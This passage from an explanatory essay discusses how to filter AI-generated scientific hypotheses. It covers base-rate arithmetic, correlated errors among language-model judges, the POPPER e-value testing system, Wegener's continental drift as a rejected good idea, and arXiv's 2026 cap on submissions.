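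Later papers can confirm a prediction of what scientists will discover, but they can't quickly confirm an idea chosen because scientists will ignore it. Theoretical scores provide some of the missing evidence, though a material with a good calculated value may be unstable or impossible to make. Sourati and Evans therefore give a reason to pursue some unfamiliar ideas, but they don't show how often those ideas succeed in the laboratory.

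The cf-PICI puzzle suggests that people can miss an idea for reasons other than distance between fields. Penadés's team knew all the relevant literature, so a map of who works on what would probably have shown their discovery as easy to reach.

### What did the confirmed proposals have in common?

The successful proposals had two features that a reader could have noticed in advance. First, most rested on known effects, not just on terms that appear together in papers. Fish oil's effects on the blood are opposite to the changes seen in Raynaud's, vorinostat had reduced fibrosis in rodents, and tails determine which bacteria a phage can enter. Second, specialists had asked a narrow question and could test the answer. Peltz's team had its organoids ready, and Penadés's team had already finished its experiments.

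But the known failures shared these features. EZH2 had support from animal experiments, and DNMT1 came from the same system in answer to the same question as the two targets that worked. To learn whether any feature F is useful, one has to compare how common it is among good and bad proposals:

$$\frac{P(\text{good}\mid F)}{P(\text{bad}\mid F)} = \frac{P(F\mid\text{good})}{P(F\mid\text{bad})}\times\frac{P(\text{good})}{P(\text{bad})}.$$

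Suppose a system makes 1,000 proposals, of which 50 are good, and 45 of the good ones rest on known effects. If 855 of the 950 bad ones also rest on known effects, then 5% of the proposals that rest on known effects are good. This is the same as the base rate, so the feature doesn't help identify good proposals. If only 95 of the bad ones rest on known effects, the share rises to 32%. The published successes would look the same in both cases.

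Proposals drop out at every stage before publication. A system discards most of its ideas, experts choose among the rest, and laboratories test those that are quick to check. Journals and companies then prefer to report the ones that worked. Some of the missing proposals may be good, such as the untested ideas about how conjugation begins, so the real success rate is unknown and not necessarily low.

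A published failure can disappear when others retell the story. A caption in the co-scientist overview by Gottweis and colleagues states that "all hypotheses generated by Co-Scientist were subsequently verified" in laboratory experiments. If "verified" means confirmed, this contradicts Guan and colleagues, who found that blocking DNMT1 did not reduce scarring. A single success can also look like several when different publications describe it. Penadés's case appears in its own paper, in that overview and at the start of Google DeepMind's article *Conjecture machines ai agents and the new validation bottleneck in science*.

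Reported confirmations can be doubtful. Ding and colleagues cite A-Lab, a robotic laboratory that reported making dozens of inorganic compounds. Researchers later questioned how it had identified them. Incomplete published records often make such checks difficult. Of the 24 research systems that Ding and colleagues examined, most of them for research on AI, 83% had released code but only 38% had released the random seeds or logs needed to reproduce a run. Nine systems ran the whole cycle of proposing and testing without human help, but an outside measurement had confirmed the results of only one, which predates language-model agents.

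King describes how Adam, a robot that studied yeast genetics in the 2000s, represented competing hypotheses in a formal language and chose experiments to tell them apart. Ding and colleagues note that this line of robots logged each hypothesis and its origin in machine-readable form, so anyone could audit their claims.

With a full log, a laboratory could measure how much a system's ranking adds. It could test the 20 highest-ranked proposals and 20 drawn at random from the rest, without telling the experimenters which are which. If 10 of the top 20 work but only 1 of the random 20 does, the ranking is valuable. If 8 of the random 20 work, the system produces good proposals but its ranking adds little. Testing the random 20 would use laboratory time on proposals that nobody expects to work, but without them the top 20 would have no comparison group.

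## Which cheap checks remove nonsense without losing good ideas?

Quick checks lose the fewest good ideas when they reject a proposal only for a specific fault that someone can confirm, such as the same claim having failed in an earlier trial. One check is rarely enough, because when good proposals are rare, even a fairly accurate check passes more bad proposals than good ones.

Suppose 10 of 1,000 proposals are fruitful. A check that passes 80% of the fruitful ones and 10% of the rest leaves 8 fruitful proposals and 99 others, so only 7.5% of the 107 survivors are fruitful. A second check with the same pass rates and independent errors leaves, on average, 6.4 fruitful proposals and 9.9 others, which raises the share to 39%. Each check multiplies the odds that a proposal is fruitful by the ratio of the two pass rates, 0.80/0.10 = 8:

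$$\frac{10}{990}\times 8\times 8 = \frac{64}{99}.$$

A third independent check would raise the share to 84%, but by then the checks would have discarded almost half of the good ideas.

### Checks with the same blind spots

A second check helps much less if the same bad proposals fool both. If each check passes a share q of the bad proposals and their verdicts have a correlation of ρ, the share that passes both is

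$$q^2+\rho\,q(1-q).$$

If q = 0.10 and the two checks are independent, about 10 of the 990 bad proposals (1%) pass both. If the checks have a correlation of 0.56, about 60 (6%) do. The same formula leaves 7.3 of the fruitful proposals at that correlation, so 11% of the proposals that pass both checks are fruitful, compared with 39% if the checks were independent.

A correlation of 0.56 is realistic for language models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured it among GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as they picked the better response in 400 pairs. The models were right about 92% of the time, but they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Their majority vote was right 93% of the time, compared with 98% for three equally accurate independent judges.

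Using models from different companies didn't solve the problem. Errors were about as correlated between leading models from different companies (0.42 on average) as among three Gemini models (0.40). The correlation between a leading model and a small open one was only 0.07, but the small models were much less accurate. A panel of six leading and five small models did slightly worse than the three leading models alone.

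These judges compared responses, so the exact correlation may not hold for hypotheses. But the same pattern appears in other tests. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that when two models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models shared more errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that language models and a cheaper kind of judge were wrong in the same places, so chaining them gained little. A database search, a calculation or an experiment is more likely than another model's opinion to catch what a model missed.

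### A box of brilliant ideas

How much filtering is worthwhile depends on the cost of a test and the value of a success. Scott Alexander's essay *Rule Thinkers In, Not Out* imagines a box that produces scientific hypotheses, half of them false and half as important as relativity. Alexander thinks this box would be the most valuable object in the world, and probably still would be with a success rate of 1%. Even 0.1% seems pretty good to him. He applies the same reasoning to people. Isaac Newton looked for codes in the Bible, but physicists could use his theory of gravity and ignore the codes.

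The base-rate example shows when Alexander is right. Suppose a full test of one proposal costs 1 unit and is always correct, and the cheap checks cost almost nothing. The table gives the value of the fruitful ideas found, minus the cost of testing every proposal that passes the checks.

| Value of a fruitful idea | No checks | One check | Two checks | Three checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −900 | −27 | 48 | 45 |
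| 50 | −500 | 293 | 304 | 250 |
| 200 | 1,000 | 1,493 | 1,264 | 1,018 |
| 1,000 | 9,000 | 7,893 | 6,384 | 5,114 |

If a fruitful idea is worth more than about 450 tests, the best policy is to test everything, because even one check would discard good ideas worth more than the tests it saves. An idea can be worth that many tests when a computer does the testing. *What's so wrong with everyone and anyone publishing "research"?* (Hahnel, 2026) gives the example of FunSearch, which combined a language model with an automatic evaluator and found new mathematical constructions. Generating many candidates was useful because the system could check them and build on the good ones.

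The argument fails when tests are expensive. Tan (2025) points out in *The Mirage of Autonomous AI Scientists* that AI doesn't make laboratory work or climate fieldwork cheaper, and that it can add to the work by producing more hypotheses to test. At a success rate of 0.1%, finding one glaucoma treatment would take about 1,000 year-long trials. The argument also fails when successes are small. Alexander's box is assumed to produce theories like relativity, but most machine proposals would add much less even if true.

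If one hypothesis in 1,000 is true, a test with a 5% false alarm rate will produce about 50 false discoveries for every true one. When machines supply plenty of ideas, judging them is the hard part. Alexander instead assumes that failures are easy to discard and that having an original idea is much harder than judging one.

Alexander also warns that if someone has had 99 stupid ideas, a seemingly good one is more likely to have a hidden flaw, and readers have less reason to spend time looking for it. A commenter who used to make the same argument replied that communities need to vet ideas so that members can build on them, and that a bad source can disrupt someone's thinking for a long time. Alexander mostly agreed and wished he had included more warnings.

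### From a literature search to a small test

It makes sense to run the quickest checks first. With fixed pass rates, the order changes the amount of work but not which proposals survive. A ten-minute check of 1,000 proposals followed by a one-day check of the 107 survivors takes about 128 working days. In the reverse order, they take about 1,002 working days.

A search for prior work usually takes the least effort of any check. It justifies rejecting a proposal only if someone has already established or refuted the same claim. A stricter rule would lose good ideas, because useful proposals often add one step to published work. The AI co-scientist's best hypothesis about how DNA travels between bacteria was close to a 2023 paper, and a filter that rejected anything similar to existing work might have discarded it. Finding no prior work is weak evidence that an idea is new, since researchers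 often don't publish failures.

The next step is to ask for a discriminating prediction, a result we would expect if the hypothesis is true but not if a rival explanation is. Suppose the hypothesis is that an allergy tablet protects glaucoma patients' sight by blocking a certain protein. A rival explanation is that patients who take it might keep more of their sight because people who treat their allergies see doctors more often. If so, patients who take other allergy drugs should do just as well. The protein hypothesis predicts that they won't, unless those drugs block the protein too. Someone with access to health records can compare the groups.

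This check removes vague claims but not arbitrary ones. If a proposal comes without a prediction, as John McKay's equation did, the checker should ask for one before rejecting it.

A second AI system can then try to refute the proposal. It should be asked for a specific objection that a person can verify, such as a counterexample, a contradictory measurement or a case where the same argument proves something false. This is more useful than asking for a score, because model judges give almost every idea a fairly high one. A proposal should fail only if the objection is correct. This rule protects good ideas from invented faults, which models may produce when told to be brutally critical. The system may still miss real faults. Stephen Hsu's generate-and-verify method used models from several companies and missed the error in his physics paper.

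Only hypotheses that pass the earlier checks need a small test, such as a pilot experiment or an analysis of existing data. This test can allow more false alarms because a stricter one will follow. In a simple comparison of two averages, a test that detects 80% of real effects of a given size needs less than half as many patients if it allows a 10% false alarm rate instead of 1%. Running a pilot with too few patients is riskier than allowing more false alarms, because it will miss many real effects.

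### How POPPER accumulates evidence

POPPER, a system named after the philosopher Karl Popper, automates small tests on existing data. Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, describe how it works:

1. One agent reads the hypothesis and the column names of the available datasets, but not the data. It proposes a measurable consequence and a matching null hypothesis.
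2. A model judge rejects the test if it has too little to do with the main hypothesis.
3. Another agent writes and runs the analysis, which produces a p-value.
4. The system converts the p-value into an e-value and multiplies it by the e-values from earlier tests. It stops when the product reaches a set threshold or it runs out of tests.

An e-value is like the payout from a bet of 1 unit against the null hypothesis. If the null hypothesis is true, the bet pays back at most 1 on average. POPPER stakes the whole payout on the next bet. Someone who makes only fair or unfavourable bets has at most a 10% chance of ever turning 1 into 10, however they decide when to stop. A threshold of 10 therefore limits the false-alarm rate to 10%, and in general a threshold of 1/α limits it to α.

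In Huang and colleagues' worked example, the conversion is

$$e=\frac{1}{2\sqrt{p}}, \qquad \int_0^1\frac{dp}{2\sqrt p}=1.$$

The integral is the average payout when the null hypothesis is true and every p-value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. A small p-value increases the evidence, while any p-value above 0.25 reduces it. The example is about whether the gene ZAP70 regulates production of interleukin-2, a protein immune cells use as a signal.

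| Test | p-value | e-value | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does ZAP70's protein interact with others in the interleukin-2 pathway? | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Does its activity vary with that of genes in the pathway? | 0.0088 | 5.33 | 2.67 |
| Do variants that change its activity also affect the pathway? | No result | 0.5 | 1.33 |
| Do rare variants go with related immune traits? | 0.00047 | 23.1 | 30.8 |

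The third e-value is inferred from the published total of 30.78, which fits only if the failed analysis was given a p-value of 1. The product of the e-values passed 10 after the fourth test, so POPPER declared the hypothesis supported.

Stopping at the first p-value below 0.10 would be much less reliable, because it gives a 41% chance of a false alarm over five independent tests.

Huang and colleagues tested POPPER on published findings from six fields and on hypotheses about genes that affect two immune signals. They made false examples by shuffling the data. With the false-alarm limit set at 10%, the actual rates across the three sets were 10.3%, 8.2% and 8.5%, and POPPER detected 64%, 58% and 59% of the true hypotheses. Fisher's method, a standard way to combine p-values, raised false alarms 17% to 31% of the time. Nine computational biologists did about as well as POPPER on one of the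 gene tasks but took almost ten times as long, though the comparison was too small to detect modest differences in performance.

The mathematical guarantee holds only if each test's null hypothesis follows from the main null hypothesis. In the ZAP70 example, most of the evidence came from the test of immune traits. A gene could affect such traits without regulating interleukin-2, so this test might succeed even if the main hypothesis were false. When the researchers removed the relevance check, the false alarm rate rose to 34% and 30% on the gene tasks. Shuffled data are easier to judge than real data about a plausible but false hypothesis, since real data contain associations with other causes. The main results come from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and current models may design better tests.

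POPPER tries to refute the null hypothesis, not the proposal. If the product stays below 10, POPPER hasn't found enough evidence for the proposal, but it hasn't shown that the proposal is false. A laboratory that dropped every such proposal would lose about 40% of the true ones. At the rates for the interleukin-2 task, if 10 of 1,000 proposals were true, 87 would pass, and about 6 of those would be true. A threshold of 100 would limit false alarms to 1%, but the ZAP70 hypothesis would not have passed it after four tests.

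### Ideas that checks would have discarded

Geologists took about fifty years to accept continental drift. In 1912 Alfred Wegener argued that the continents had once been joined and then moved apart (Pellegrini, 2019). American geologists called the idea "unscientific" (Oreskes, *The Rejection of Continental Drift*, 1999). The British geologist Philip Lake accused Wegener of "advocating a cause" and ignoring contrary facts (*Continental Drift*, Discover).

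Wegener suggested that the Earth's rotation and the tidal pull of the Sun and Moon might move the continents, but both forces were far too weak. According to *Wegener Continental Drift*, he knew that he lacked a mechanism but thought the evidence justified further discussion.

Historians disagree about why geologists rejected continental drift. Oreskes (2011), in *Plate tectonics*, disputes the usual explanation that it lacked a mechanism, and quotes a geologist who wrote in 1926 that drift promised to solve "certain troublesome enigmas". *American Intransigence* (2007) argues that the critics' papers at a well-known 1926 symposium were too weak to justify rejecting it.

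An AI system asked to refute Wegener's proposal of continental drift could have correctly objected that the forces he suggested were too weak. That objection defeats his explanation of why continents move, but not his claim that they do. Whoever runs such a check should therefore record which part of a proposal an objection defeats and keep the rest. They should also keep rejected proposals on file, because a new kind of evidence can make them easy to test. The decisive evidence for drift came decades later, from the magnetism of ancient rocks.

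We can't estimate from Wegener's case how often checks reject good ideas, because people remember the rejected ideas that turned out to be right. *Bias against novelty in science* (Wang, Veugelers and Stephan, 2016) gives some evidence of bias against unfamiliar work. It examined about a million papers from 2001 and counted a paper as novel if it cited a pair of journals that no earlier paper had cited together, with more weight for pairs from distant subjects. About 11% of the papers were novel, and those in the top 1% of their field by novelty counted as highly novel.

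Highly novel papers had 40% higher odds of being among the 1% most cited in their field and year. But they were less likely to be among the most cited during their first three years, and they appeared in journals with an 18% lower impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite a journal. A model trained to judge papers by their early citations would learn to reject some papers that later became influential.

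Novel papers have a real but small advantage. If an ordinary paper has a 1% chance of becoming one of the most cited, 40% higher odds raise that to about 1.4%. The study included only papers that had passed peer review, so it doesn't show what reviewers rejected. The results support keeping some unfamiliar proposals, but not favouring a proposal merely because it is strange.

It is hard for a laboratory to measure how often a check rejects good ideas by testing a few rejected proposals. In the base-rate example, the first check rejects 893 proposals, of which only 2 are fruitful. Testing 50 of them at random would find a fruitful one only about 11% of the time. It is better to mix 50 ideas that later proved fruitful in with the proposals, describing each as it was before anyone tested it. If the check passes 40 of them, its pass rate for good ideas is about 80%. These ideas have to be unpublished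 or very recent, or a model may recognise them.

### Limits on authors

A rule can also limit how much each person submits, whatever the content. Monthly submissions to the preprint archive arXiv nearly doubled, from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026. On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited every submitter to two new papers a month and three active submissions at a time. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calls the cap a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools.

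The case for the cap is that authors can now write papers faster than volunteers can check them. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said that a small share of authors send many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time. He said good papers can wait days or weeks as a result (Gault, 2026). A cap also makes authors choose their best work, and they often know which of their results matter most.

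Hahnel compares a collection of 1,000 papers that includes 100 useful ones with a collection of 100,000 that includes 1,000 useful ones. The larger collection has ten times as many useful papers. But someone who has time to read only 1,000 papers, chosen at random, would find 100 useful ones in the smaller collection and about 10 in the larger. Hahnel's strongest objection to indiscriminate publishing is that authors benefit from making claims while other people do most of the checking.

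Avasthi (2026) argues that the cap on submissions restricts the wrong people. A laboratory with three papers ready after two years of work has to wait, while a business that sells fake papers can use several submitters. Rejected papers count towards the cap, which discourages authors from taking chances on unusual work. The blogger telescoper (2026) also expects large collaborations to get around the cap by having different members submit.

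The cap improves the share of good papers only if the ones it keeps out are worse than the rest. Dietterich's statement suggests they are, but it includes no figures. Submissions reached a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026), but the total might have been higher without the cap.

arXiv also penalises faults in the content. Authors risk a year's suspension if a paper contains clear evidence of unchecked AI output, such as references to papers that don't exist, as CERN Courier (2026) reports. Anyone can confirm this fault, and careful papers seldom have it, so the check itself should reject little good work. The suspension is less precise, because it also keeps out any good papers the author writes that year.

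Avasthi would prefer faster treatment for papers that link their claims to raw data, code and a record of what AI tools did. Machines would check whether the statistics can be reproduced. This suits finished research better than new hypotheses, which may have no data yet, but the system that proposed a hypothesis can still supply a log of its search.
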